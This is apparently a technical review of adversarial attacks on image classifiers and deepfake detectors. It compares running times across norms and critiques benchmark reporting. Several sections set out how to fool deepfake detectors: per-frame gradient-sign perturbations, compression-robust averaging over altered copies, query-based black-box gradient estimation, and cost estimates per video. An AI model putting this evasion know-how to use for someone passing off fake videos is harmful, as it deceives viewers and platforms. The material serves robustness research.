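The published scores also seem unreliable for attacks that often fail. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and computed no gradient. It was counted as succeeding on 5.2 per cent of images, which is the network's ordinary error rate. It should have scored 0 under L∞, but its published score is 66, higher than FGSM's 56.2. The scores are safer to use for attacks that succeed on nearly every image.

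### Running times under each norm

AttackBench's main table lists a total running time for each attack without saying how many images it covers. The time almost certainly covers one batch of 128 images, so PGD's 281.8 seconds works out to 2.2 seconds per image. If PGD had processed the whole test set of 10,000 images in that time, each pass would have taken about 14 millionths of a second, which is implausibly fast for these networks. When PGD processed images one at a time, it took 10.0 seconds per image.

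The time column also gives each attack's time on the slowest of the five CIFAR-10 networks, while the scores and pass counts beside it are averages over all five. Two times in the table may therefore come from different networks. For example, PGD's listed time of 281.8 seconds comes from a network trained to resist attack, while the 692.3 seconds for one library's basic iterative method come from the undefended network, where PGD took 260.9 seconds. The version that Cinà and colleagues published at a 2025 conference reports times the same way.

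The times below all come from the same adversarially trained network, as do the pass counts. The scores are averages over the five networks.

| Attack | Norm | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 40 | 20 | 7.9 | 62.9% |
| PGD | L∞ | 1,000 | 990 | 281.8 | 93.2% |
| DDN | L2 | 999 | 999 | 278.0 | 92.9% |
| σ-zero | L0 | 999 | 999 | 292.2 | 98.4% |
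| Carlini-Wagner (ART library) | L∞ | 1,331 | 648 | 2,314.4 | 62.5% |

The L∞, L2 and L0 attacks in the middle rows each used about 2,000 passes and took nearly the same time. The L2 attack was the fastest, and the slowest took 5 per cent longer. L∞ attacks had both the shortest and the longest times in the table.

PGD, DDN and σ-zero differ in more than their norms, so a better test runs one attack under several norms. The library AdvLib has four attacks that allow this. FMN is the attack of Pintor and colleagues, and PDPGD is another minimum-norm attack. These are the times in seconds on the same adversarially trained network:

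| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 278.8 | 276.7 | 275.3 | 275.2 |
| PDPGD | 280.4 | 279.6 | 281.5 | 284.6 |
| APGD | – | 284.2 | 277.3 | 278.2 |
| PGD | – | – | 274.3 | 281.8 |

All 13 times are within 4 per cent of each other. On the undefended network, FMN was slowest under L∞, at 271.2 seconds, and fastest under L2, at 262.3. Differences this small are probably noise, especially because Cinà and colleagues measured them on a shared computing cluster.

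The norm can still affect how well an implementation works. On the adversarially trained network, AdvLib's PGD scored 95.9 per cent under L∞ but only 29.4 under L2, in almost the same time. Another library's L2 version of PGD scored 94.9 on that network, and AdvLib's APGD, which chooses its step sizes automatically, scored 95.7, so L2 isn't inherently the problem. The cause is probably a default setting that doesn't suit L2, such as the step size.

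### Steps, code and the network under attack

Running time depends far more on the network under attack than on the norm. With the same number of passes, σ-zero took 4.3 seconds on the fastest of the five networks and 292.2 seconds on the slowest, a 68-fold difference.

The number of steps matters almost as much. FGSM's 60 passes took 7.9 seconds, about a thirty-sixth of PGD's time, even though AttackBench unnecessarily recomputed FGSM's gradient for each ε. But FGSM's low score means that it needs larger perturbations than the stronger attacks to get the same images misclassified.

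Different implementations of the same attack can also take very different times. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack took 2,314.4 seconds in the ART library and 264.6 in AdvLib on the same network. Both made a similar number of passes through the network, so most of ART's extra time must have gone on other work. ART's version also scored lower on that network, at 81.1 per cent against 94.9 for AdvLib's.

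APGD shows how easily someone could mistake an effect of the code for an effect of the norm. The table gives running times in seconds for three programs on two networks:

| APGD code | Trained network, L2 | Trained network, L∞ | Undefended network, L2 | Undefended network, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 709.2 | 446.6 | 396.7 | 711.5 |
| AdvLib | 277.3 | 278.2 | 263.1 | 263.7 |
| ART | 583.1 | 367.1 | 289.0 | 390.0 |

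With the original code, L∞ attacks were much faster than L2 attacks on the trained network but slower on the undefended one. AdvLib's version took the same time under both norms. Much of AdvLib's speed advantage probably comes from letting each image in a batch have its own ε. An attacker who uses one ε for every frame of a video wouldn't need that feature, so the original code might be no slower for them.

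The three programs also differ in how well they work. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD averaged 90.9 per cent optimality and ART's version about 26 per cent. Cinà and colleagues attributed the gap to the number of random starting points. ART uses five for each ε and the others use one, so ART's version runs out of passes before it has tried the smaller values of ε. On ImageNet under L∞, the original scored 39.1 per cent and AdvLib's version 97.0 per cent. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the loss that Croce and Hein designed for networks that assign nearly all the probability to one class.

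AttackBench doesn't report memory use, which can be the tighter limit for large frames. VFGA, an L0 attack that stops early, took 106.2 seconds on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, less than half of σ-zero's time. But when Cinà and colleagues measured memory for the σ-zero paper, VFGA needed more than 40 gigabytes for a batch of 16 ImageNet photographs, compared with less than 1 gigabyte for σ-zero on the undefended network. VFGA also failed on 36 per cent of images in AttackBench's ImageNet tests.

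### What is left of the claim that L∞ attacks are cheaper

With the same code and the same number of steps, an L∞ attack takes about as long as an L2 or L0 attack. The familiar L∞ attacks are fast because they take few steps and use a limit set in advance. At AttackBench's speed, 20 steps of L∞ PGD with a fixed ε would take about 0.04 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 80 seconds for 1,800 images, and 20 L2 steps with a fixed ε would take about as long. The full search with 2,000 passes would take 66 minutes for the same 1,800 images.

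A weaker claim, that attacks need fewer steps under L∞, might still hold. AttackBench contains one example that supports it, an attack called TrustRegion that adjusts its step size as it runs and stops early. On the adversarially trained network, its L∞ version succeeded on every image in 26.6 seconds, with a score of 92.1 per cent. The L2 version took 221.0 seconds and succeeded on only 37.5 per cent of images. On the undefended network, the L∞ version took 3.5 seconds, and two variants of the L2 version took 11.1 and 58.9 seconds with slightly higher scores.

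TrustRegion is an exception, but it's a single attack with default settings, and DeepFool doesn't follow the same pattern. On the adversarially trained network, one library's DeepFool took 17.4 seconds under L∞ and 15.7 under L2. When an attack stops at its first success, the number of steps it needs also can't be compared neutrally across norms, because a larger ε makes the attack finish sooner and no conversion gives the L2 limit equivalent to an L∞ limit of 8/255.

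Minimum-norm attacks don't necessarily find smaller perturbations than fixed-budget ones. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, APGD with a search over ε scored 97.5 per cent, while PDPGD, which minimises the distortion directly, scored 90.8 per cent. None of the attacks that ranked first under each norm uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench without adding measurements. It states that APGD needs more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet, which is too strong as a general statement. The original APGD did take longer than PDPGD under L1 (1,085.9 seconds against 339.2), but AdvLib's APGD was faster than PDPGD under L∞ (334.0 seconds against 409.1).

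AttackBench gives every attack its own 2,000 passes, so the "best attack" in its score takes much more computation than any attack it ranks. Running all 33 of its L∞ implementations to the limit would take 66,000 passes per image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead sets one computation limit for a whole group of attacks and studies how to divide it among them to get as close as possible to the best combined result. It also points out that optimality is relative to the attacks in the pool. A new attack that found smaller perturbations would lower the scores of the existing ones.

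### How weak attacks overstate robustness

Saving computation makes a test of a model less reliable. An attack can only show that a network is vulnerable. If it fails, either the network resists perturbations of that size or the attack wasn't good enough to find one that works.

The σ-zero experiments show this difference because Cinà and colleagues repeated their tests with a tenth of the steps. One network they tested had been trained to resist L∞ attacks and classified 89.7 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table below gives its accuracy when an attack may change up to 50 of the 3,072 colour values in an image.

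| Attack | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 89.7% | 57.5% |
| FMN | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| σ-zero | 11.7% | 4.6% |

Changing at most 50 values can cause almost any image to be misclassified, but a tester who ran PDPGD for 100 steps would conclude that such changes had no effect. More steps help, but a better attack helps more, since σ-zero with 100 steps beat the other two attacks with 1,000. It took 0.08 seconds per image, compared with 0.73 for the longer run.

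Running an attack with no limit on distortion can reveal some of these failures. The attack should always succeed, because it could in principle turn the image into a completely different one. A success rate below 100 per cent therefore points to a fault in the attack or too few steps. On another network, FMN failed on 56 per cent of images with 100 steps, even with no limit on the number of changes, but succeeded on all of them with 1,000 steps.

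Running σ-zero for 1,000 steps isn't enough to establish how robust the L∞-trained network is. With a limit of 24 changed values and an early stop, σ-zero fooled the network on 77.1 per cent of images in up to 1,000 steps and 80.9 per cent in up to 5,000. Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients, reached 82.9 per cent with up to 10,000 forward passes. It also used fewer passes on average, about 2,550 compared with 3,230 for σ-zero. At a limit of 50 values, σ-zero had the higher success rate, at 96.8 per cent compared with 94.8 for Sparse-RS.

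An attack can also do well on most networks and fail on one. One of AttackBench's five networks has a defence that obscures its gradients, so that they no longer point towards useful perturbations. FAB, an attack that steps towards its estimate of the decision boundary, scored between 96.6 and 98.4 per cent under L∞ on the other four networks but only 0.6 per cent on this one. AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8 per cent there and took 45.6 seconds, compared with 42.0 for FAB. This result supports Cinà and colleagues' recommendation to combine attacks.

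### Resistance to one norm under another

Testing with a strong attack under only one norm can also make a network seem more secure than it is. On RobustBench, the network in the last table keeps 59.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard L∞ limit, but σ-zero reduces its accuracy to 4.6 per cent by changing at most 50 values, or 1.6 per cent of the image.

The other networks in the σ-zero experiments show a similar pattern. The table groups eight CIFAR-10 networks by the norm they were trained against and gives results for σ-zero with 1,000 steps.

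| Trained against | Networks | Median number of values changed | Accuracy at 24 values | Accuracy at 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 5 | 1% | 0% |
| L∞ | 3 | 10 to 13 | 19 to 26% | 3 to 6% |
| L2 | 2 | 11 to 15 | 24 to 25% | 2 to 6% |
| L1 | 2 | 20 to 32 | 45 to 61% | 17 to 27% |

L∞ training helps against L0 attacks, at least doubling the number of values an attacker typically has to change. But 13 values are still less than half a per cent of the image, and hardly any images are still classified correctly when an attacker can change 50. Training against L1 helps more, probably because an L1 limit, like an L0 limit, allows large changes to a few values. The networks also differ in design and training data, so the norm may not explain the whole gap.

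Median numbers of changed values can mislead, because they count images that the network gets wrong before any attack as needing zero changes. On ImageNet, with up to 50 changed values, one L∞-trained network classified 12.6 per cent of images correctly and another 34.9 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the undefended network. The first network's median was nevertheless lower than the undefended network's, at 3 values against 5, because it misclassifies 37 per cent of clean photographs, compared with 23 per cent for the undefended network.

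Protection under one limit carries over poorly to another because L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √n · L∞. A CIFAR-10 network that resisted every perturbation with an L∞ distortion of up to 8/255 would be guaranteed to resist L2 perturbations only up to a length of 0.031. Perfect resistance up to an L2 length of 0.5, a common limit for these images, would cover L∞ perturbations of only up to about 2.3 grey levels. Neither guarantee covers a change of 0.6 to a single value. An L0 attack can move a value across the whole range from 0 to 1, which is 32 times the usual L∞ limit, so training on L∞ perturbations never includes a change that large.

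A model can be trained against several norms at once, but this takes much more computation. Ordinary training takes one gradient evaluation per image in each pass through the data. Training on images attacked with ten steps of PGD takes 11, ten for the attack and one to update the network. Running a ten-step attack under each of three norms and training on the most damaging result takes about 31. In a video network that classifies clips of 16 frames, each evaluation processes all 16 frames, so one clip takes the equivalent of about 496 single-frame evaluations, compared with 16 in ordinary training.

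Testing under a second norm takes far less computation than training against it. At 0.08 seconds per image, a 100-step σ-zero run over 1,800 CIFAR-10 images would take about two and a half minutes. A run that short reduced the L∞-trained network's accuracy from 89.7 to 11.7 per cent. Larger frames would take longer, but a tester can attack a sample of them because the aim is only to estimate how often the attack works.

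## Attacking a deepfake video frame by frame

A deepfake is an image or video in which software has replaced or altered a person's face. Detectors classify images and videos as real or fake, and to pass off a fake video as real, an attacker has to fool the detector on most of its frames. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) chose an L∞ limit, partly for speed. They say that attacks based on FGSM, which optimise for L∞, take less time than attacks that optimise for L2 or L0, and that this matters because a video can have thousands of frames. Their attack needed very little computation, but probably not because of the norm.

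### From face crop to finished video

The attack mainly targets detectors that classify each frame separately. Such a detector finds the face with a tracking program, crops it, resizes the crop and passes it to a neural network. Hussain and colleagues attacked two networks, XceptionNet and the more compact MesoNet, using fake videos made by four methods and drawn from FaceForensics++, a standard research collection. Without an attack, XceptionNet recognised 92 to 98 per cent of the fakes, depending on the method, and MesoNet recognised 77 to 90 per cent.

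In the white-box version, the attacker knows the whole detector, including the face tracker, and treats each frame as follows:

1. Crop the face.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, working back through the network and the resizing to the pixels of the crop.
3. Move every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that makes the label "real" more likely, keeping the total change within 16/255.
4. Repeat until the network labels the face real, or for 100 steps at most.
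5. Paste the crop back into the frame.

The loss is max(score for "fake" − score for "real", 0), which is the loss from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with only two labels. An attacker can evidently combine it with an L∞ limit just as well. (The printed update formula clips each single step, not the total change. The reported distortions never exceed 16/255, so the program presumably clipped the total.)

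The table shows how often XceptionNet classified fake frames as real, averaged over the four kinds of fake. MJPEG is a video format that saves every frame as a JPEG image.

| Attack | Average L∞ distortion | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.004 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| White-box, compression-robust | 0.013 | 99.91% | 98.23% |
| Black-box | 0.045 | 94.73% | 63.69% |
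| Black-box, compression-robust | 0.047 | 96.19% | 83.94% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different averages for some of these, such as 98.07 instead of 98.23 per cent.)

These percentages count frames, not videos. After MJPEG compression, the basic white-box attack fooled XceptionNet on only 43 per cent of frames for two of the four kinds of fake, so a service that judged each video by the majority of its frames would still have caught many of those videos. For a third kind, made with the NeuralTextures method, the attack still fooled it on 95 per cent of frames. The paper doesn't give XceptionNet's accuracy on unattacked videos saved as MJPEG, so compression alone may have caused some of these errors.

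### Surviving compression

Video sites compress what people upload, and compression discards fine detail, which includes much of a faint perturbation. Hussain and colleagues therefore looked for perturbations that still work after the image has changed a little. At each step they made 12 altered copies of the face: three blurred, three with added noise, three shifted by up to 20 pixels, and three shrunk and enlarged again. They averaged the loss over the copies,

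loss(x) = (1/12) · (loss of copy 1 + … + loss of copy 12),

and followed the gradient of the average. This technique is called expectation over transformation. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so one step takes 12 gradient evaluations instead of one.

The resulting perturbations survived JPEG compression, even though it is not one of the four alterations. They also largely survived H.264, the usual format for online video. At the compression setting that FaceForensics++ uses for its low-quality videos, the attack still fooled XceptionNet on 80 per cent of frames and MesoNet on 91 per cent.

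Most of this improvement, from 58 to 98 per cent, came with larger perturbations. The robust attack changed pixels about three times as much as the basic one, and larger changes survive compression better. When both attacks had an L∞ distortion of 0.008, about two grey levels, the basic one succeeded on 74.69 per cent of MJPEG frames and the robust one on 84.96 per cent, so averaging over copies gained about 10 percentage points at equal distortion.

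The robust attack was hardly needed against MesoNet. The basic attack still succeeded on 92.72 per cent of frames after MJPEG compression, and the robust attack raised this to 99.50 per cent.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can only submit frames and read the detector's scores has to estimate the gradient. Hussain and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), which probe the detector with random noise. Let F(x) be the probability that the detector gives to "real", let u be a pattern of random noise, and let σ be a small number that sets its strength. The attacker submits the frame with the noise added and again with it subtracted, and computes

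u · [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / 2σ.

When the attacker adds a small amount of random noise, σu, to a frame, the change in the score F divided by σ is close to g·u, where g is the gradient of F. Multiplying this by u gives a vector that points along u if the noise raises the score and the opposite way if it lowers it. The average of (g·u)u over many random patterns is g, because the contributions from unrelated pixels cancel. The attacker averages over a few patterns, takes the sign of the result and makes an ordinary gradient-sign step.

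The basic black-box attack's gradient estimate is very rough because it used a sample size of only 20 for each step, while a colour crop of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Many steps therefore move pixels in unhelpful directions, which explains why the average distortion was 0.045, compared with 0.004 with the true gradient.

The basic attack averaged 985 queries per frame. The paper's text gives 20 queries per step, which would mean about 49 steps per frame, but its pseudocode has 40, which would mean about 25. The compression-robust version used a sample size of 80 and averaged 2,153 queries per frame. It helped against XceptionNet but barely helped against MesoNet, where the success rate after MJPEG compression rose from 78.18 to 78.33 per cent.

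The longer journal version, *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), concedes that a service can easily block both kinds of attack. Keeping the model private prevents the white-box attack, and limiting the number of queries prevents the black-box one.

### The computation for a whole video

The test set has 70 videos for each manipulation method, with 29,764 frames in all, or about 425 per video, which is 14 seconds at 30 frames a second. At 100 steps per frame, the basic white-box attack can use at most 42,500 gradient evaluations per video. With 12 copies per step, the maximum is 510,000.

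The basic black-box attack takes about 419,000 queries per video on average, and the robust one takes about 915,000. Some videos need more than these averages. At ten queries a second, 419,000 queries would take nearly 12 hours, and most services would notice them.

The white-box attack almost certainly stayed far below its limit of 16 levels. Its average distortion on XceptionNet was 0.004, about the size of one step (1/255, or 0.0039). The first step changes nearly every pixel value by one level, and the second moves some of them to two levels unless every gradient reverses its sign. Until the attack reaches its limit, the largest change in levels therefore practically equals the number of steps, so most frames must have passed as real after a single step.

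If so, a 425-frame video took about 500 gradient evaluations, roughly one per frame plus 100 for each of the few frames on which the attack failed. By the same reasoning, MesoNet took about 1,400, more than half of them on the 2 per cent of frames where the attack failed. The compression-robust attack on XceptionNet averaged a little over three levels. At 12 evaluations per step, that suggests about 17,000 per video, a thirtieth of the maximum.

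One step was enough here partly because the detector has only two labels, so a deepfake has to cross just one decision boundary. Getting a classifier to assign an ImageNet photograph one chosen label out of a thousand is much harder.

*RAID* helps convert these counts into running times. It ran ten-step attacks on seven detectors at once, which takes 70 gradient evaluations per image, and the job took 8 hours on one A100 graphics card. It doesn't specify whether that covers 24,000 images under one L∞ limit or under all three it used, so the speed was between 58 and 175 evaluations a second. Rony and colleagues' L2 attacks on ImageNet photographs ran at about 170 a second. At that rate, 500 evaluations take 3 seconds and 42,500 take about 4 minutes.

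The choice of network can change these times greatly. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) timed attacks on action-recognition networks, also on an A100. They limited white-box attacks to 20 steps and, under L∞, to changes of at most 8/255. The average time per video was 2.3 seconds for the fastest network and 35.7 seconds for the slowest, a 16-fold difference, even though the average numbers of steps were similar (13 and 15). These networks receive clips sampled from a video, so the times don't include perturbing every frame.

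### Does the speed come from L∞?

Hussain and colleagues' paper contains no evidence for its claim that L∞ attacks are faster, because they ran no L2 or L0 attacks and didn't time their own attacks. The 2021 version repeats the claim almost word for word. The claim is also about FGSM, which takes one step, whereas Hussain and colleagues' attack may take 100.

Attacking a video frame by frame is slow with the L2 attack that most people had in mind in 2020. Carlini and Wagner's most careful experiments used 200,000 steps per image. With that many steps per frame, a 425-frame video would need 85 million gradient evaluations, or about six days at 170 a second. But that attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, while Hussain and colleagues accepted any that worked within 16/255.

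A fair comparison would give the L2 attack a fixed limit too and let it stop at its first success. It would probably then be just as fast on XceptionNet, because a small L2 step makes at least as much progress as a sign step of equal L2 length. A frame that passes as real after one small sign step should usually also pass after one L2 step, though *Adversarial Deepfakes* didn't test this.

Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, used both L∞ and L2 attacks on single images. They made 5,000 fake celebrity faces and trained two common networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, to tell them from real ones. They then attacked the test images with FGSM, an L∞ attack, at an ε of 0.02 (about five grey levels), and with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. For the black-box tests, they made the perturbations on one network and tried them on the other. The table shows how many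 of the fakes each network still detected.

| Network | No attack | FGSM, white-box | L2, white-box | FGSM, black-box | L2, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 26.6% |
| ResNet | 95.4% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 4.6% |

The L2 attack did better than FGSM against ResNet, but FGSM did better against VGG in the black-box test. Both attacks reduced VGG's accuracy to zero in the white-box test. The L2 attack took around two minutes per image, so a 425-frame video would take about 14 hours. Gandhi and Jain left VGG out of their tests of one defence partly because the attack was so slow.

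Their settings explain the delay. They tried five values of the constant c, with up to 1,000 steps for each, so an image could need 5,000 gradient evaluations, compared with one for FGSM. They also required the score for "real" to exceed the score for "fake" by 200, far more than it takes to change the label. Because the attacks can differ so much in step count, comparing their running times reveals little about L∞ and L2.

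The next table compares the white-box attacks for a 425-frame video. All times assume 170 evaluations a second. DDN is the L2 attack of Rony and colleagues.

| Attack | Norm | Evaluations per frame | Evaluations per video | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, stopping at first success (estimate) | L∞ | 1 to 2 | 500 | 3 seconds |
| Gradient sign, all 100 steps | L∞ | 100 | 42,500 | 4 minutes |
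| DDN, 100 steps | L2 | 100 | 42,500 | 4 minutes |
| Gradient sign with 12 copies, all 100 steps | L∞ | 1,200 | 510,000 | 50 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner, Gandhi and Jain's settings | L2 | 5,000 | 2.1 million | 3.5 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each | L2 | 200,000 | 85 million | 6 days |

When Hussain and colleagues made their choice, there was already an L2 attack, DDN (2018), that used no more evaluations than the 100-step maximum. L0 attacks have since become fast too. At its speed on ImageNet photographs, the fixed-budget version of σ-zero would take about 26 seconds to attack 425 frames, if a deepfake detector were equally easy to fool.

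The attack on one frame doesn't depend on the result for the frame before, so a graphics card can process many frames at once, and ten cards sharing a video can finish in about a tenth of the time. The total computation stays the same, but the number of frames becomes much less of an obstacle. Frames can be processed in parallel under any norm. Computing one perturbation and adding it to every frame of any video, as in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020), avoids attacking each frame separately.

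Speed matters most for live video. At 30 frames a second, a card that can run 170 evaluations a second can complete only five per frame, too few for 100 steps of either DDN or gradient sign. Someone who uploads a finished video can usually wait four minutes, or even overnight.

### Detectors that look at several frames

Some detectors judge a short sequence of frames, because fakes can contain unnatural changes from one frame to the next. Hussain and colleagues attacked one such detector, which takes seven face crops at a time, spaced 1/15 of a second apart. The detector came from the team that finished third in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. The white-box attacker backpropagates through the whole network to get gradients for all seven frames together.

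| Attack | Average L∞ distortion | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.037 | 100% | 77.67% |
| White-box, compression-robust | 0.059 | 100% | 100% |
| Black-box | 0.061 | 87.99% | 24.43% |
| Black-box, compression-robust | 0.062 | 88.21% | 51.02% |

The basic attack needed an average distortion of 0.037, or about nine grey levels, compared with one level for XceptionNet. With steps of one level, that takes at least nine steps on average, and every step processes seven frames. The attack therefore needed about nine times as much computation per frame, if processing a frame once takes the same computation in both networks. The perturbation would also be easier to see, since viewers begin to notice changes at around eight levels.

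The use of several frames may not explain the difference in results, because the two detectors also differ in design and training data, and the researchers tested them on different videos. According to the 2021 paper, the two best entries in the competition judged frames one by one.

*Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on detectors that take clips of 25 frames. It measures AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. The AUC of RealForensics, a leading detector, fell from 91.5 to 1.1 per cent under ten steps of L∞ PGD and to 1.4 per cent under the compression-robust attack from *Adversarial Deepfakes*. It fell to 0.0 under an attack labelled CW2, presumably the Carlini-Wagner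 L2 attack. An L2 attack on video clips was therefore practical for a research team, although the paper doesn't report how long the attacks took.

Khan and colleagues also trained RealForensics to resist attack, which raised its AUC to 80.7 per cent under PGD and 82.8 per cent under CW2. Its AUC on unattacked videos was 89.8 per cent. They trained it on five-step PGD attacks and tested it with ten steps, so an attack with more steps might well lower the AUC further.

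An attacker can also exploit detectors that rely on motion without computing gradients. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, filtered out flicker at chosen rates from the brightness of small patches of the face. In tests on nine detectors that use several frames, the AUC fell by up to 41.2 per cent for recurrent networks, which process frames in order, and by up to 30.6 per cent for transformers. The filter has no L∞, L2 or L0 limit, so these results can't be compared with the others at equal distortion.

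### Newer detectors

Newer detectors than XceptionNet and MesoNet have so far also been easy to fool when the attacker knows the model. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports that PGD defeated every existing detector tested and reduced several to zero accuracy. In *RAID*, ten attack steps at 16/255 lowered the AUC of five detectors of AI-generated images to 0.00, and that of the other two to 0.03 and 0.05 (guessing gives 0.5).

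Even fewer steps can be enough. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors, including XceptionNet, with an L∞ limit of 9/255. Four steps of PGD succeeded on 99.6 per cent of images, and FGSM on 71.7 per cent. At four steps per frame, a 425-frame video needs 1,700 gradient evaluations. FGSM's lower score is consistent with the estimate that one step was usually enough in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, because FGSM jumps the full nine levels at once and can overshoot, whereas the earlier attack moved one level, checked the label and continued if necessary.

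Serrano and colleagues also retrained the detectors on attacked images. When the training data included images from three kinds of attack, the average success rate of white-box attacks fell to 1.1 per cent. However, they had made the test images by attacking the original detectors, not the retrained ones. A real white-box attacker would compute new gradients for the retrained network and would probably succeed far more often. On a different collection of deepfakes, the same training slightly raised the success rate, from 53.0 to 59.1 per cent.

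*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) reports that more varied training data and features that depend less on what a picture shows make detectors more resistant to attack, even without any attacked images in training. Those gains are against known attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the new design might undo some of them.

Keeping the model secret helps more, though it protects less than a first test suggests. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors and attacked each with an L∞ limit of 8/255, using a version of AutoAttack and a Carlini-Wagner-style attack that averages over random alterations of the image. The white-box attacks succeeded 99.78 and 99.96 per cent of the time, respectively. The same images fooled the other detectors only 7.21 and 19.52 per cent of the time on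 average.

Results vary widely around the average, because an image made for one detector may fail where an image made for another succeeds. Mamede and colleagues therefore counted how often at least one perturbation worked, excluding detectors that shared the target's network design or had been trained on all of its fake training images. Even so, at least one perturbation from the Carlini-Wagner-style attack worked on 62.59 per cent of images, and adding AutoAttack raised this to 64.48 per cent. These are upper limits, since the attacker would need some feedback from the target to know which perturbation to use.

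Such an attack takes far more computation than a white-box one. The Carlini-Wagner-style attack runs for 100 steps with ten altered copies per step, or 1,000 gradient evaluations per image. For a target trained on one type of fake, 30 of the other detectors meet the conditions, so each image takes 30,000 evaluations. A 425-frame video would need nearly 13 million. At 170 a second, that would take about 21 hours, compared with a few seconds for an attacker who has the detector itself. Both attacks use an L∞ limit, so the norm doesn't explain the difference.

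## How distortion adds up over many frames

The running times for a 425-frame deepfake came from multiplying the computation for one frame by the number of frames, but distortion doesn't always multiply this way. Suppose an attacker changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour frame by 8/255. The frame has 150,528 values, so its L2 distortion is √150,528 × 8/255, or 12.2. The table shows the distortion when the attacker does the same to 1,000 frames and measures the whole video as one long list of numbers.

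| Norm | One frame | 1,000 frames | Growth over T equal frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | None |
| L2 | 12.2 | 385 | √T |
| L0 | 150,528 | 150.5 million | T |

The L∞ distortion of a video is that of its most distorted frame, L0 is the total over all frames, and L2 is the square root of the summed squares of the frame distortions. If all T frames have the same L2 distortion, the video's L2 distortion is √T times that of one frame, or about 32 times for 1,000 frames.

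### One budget for the whole video

An L2 budget of 12.2 for all 1,000 frames restricts the attacker far more. Spread evenly, it allows an L2 distortion of 0.385 per frame, or about a quarter of a grey level per value. Saving the video with 8 bits per value rounds these changes away. The attacker could also use the whole budget on one frame, moving each of its values by eight levels, or change 148 values anywhere in the video from 0 to 1.

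A small whole-video budget can still be dangerous if the attacker spreads it unevenly. Changing one value in 16 by a full grey level uses the same 12.2, and rounding doesn't remove the change. DDN, which rounds to whole levels as it runs, needed an average distortion of only 0.383 on ImageNet photographs. A thousand frames with that much distortion each have a combined L2 distortion of 12.1. So a budget that looks negligible per pixel might be nearly enough to cause an undefended model to misclassify every frame, if the frames are about as easy to attack as those photographs.

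A linear model shows how the budget has to grow with length. Suppose a classifier gives each frame the score w·x and averages the scores over T frames, so that each weight counts only 1/T as much as it would for a single frame. The largest shifts in the average are then:

- ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) under an L∞ limit of ε, whatever the length
- B‖w‖₂/√T under a whole-video L2 limit of B
- roughly 1/T of the single-frame shift under a whole-video L0 limit

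Over 1,000 frames, an attacker with a fixed L2 budget can produce about 1/32 of the shift possible on one frame, and an attacker with a fixed L0 budget about 1/1,000. To keep the attack equally strong, the L2 budget must grow with √T and the L0 budget with T, where T is the number of frames. This is the same as setting a budget per frame. An L∞ budget needs no adjustment, which is convenient when videos vary in length.

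*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), which attacks large general-purpose video models, fixes the L∞ limit at 8/255 in all its experiments. It uses 20 steps of 1/255 for every task except locating actions within a video, where it uses four steps of 2/255 to save computation.

### Averages that don't mean the same thing

To compare videos of different lengths, papers often report an average instead of a total. Dividing the L2 distortion by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change, which is eight grey levels for both the single frame and the 1,000-frame video above. Other papers average the absolute changes. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) defines the mean absolute perturbation as

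(|r₁| + … + |r_M|)/M,

where rᵢ is the perturbation of frame i and M is the number of frames, on a scale of 0 to 255.

An average doesn't show how the attacker distributed the changes across frames. A mean of one grey level can come from changing every frame by one level or every eighth frame by eight levels. The second version has eight times the L∞ distortion and would look like a series of flashes. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) therefore plots the mean absolute perturbation frame by frame. In its examples, the perturbation shrinks over the video, but the network still mislabels the later frames.

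Papers also disagree about failed attacks. According to *Efficient Robustness Assessment*, several earlier papers averaged distortion and query counts over successful attacks only, whereas it includes every test video. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) takes a third approach and counts each failure at the maximum distortion allowed:

average = f × (mean distortion of successes) + (1 − f) × (maximum),

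where f is the share of attacks that succeed.

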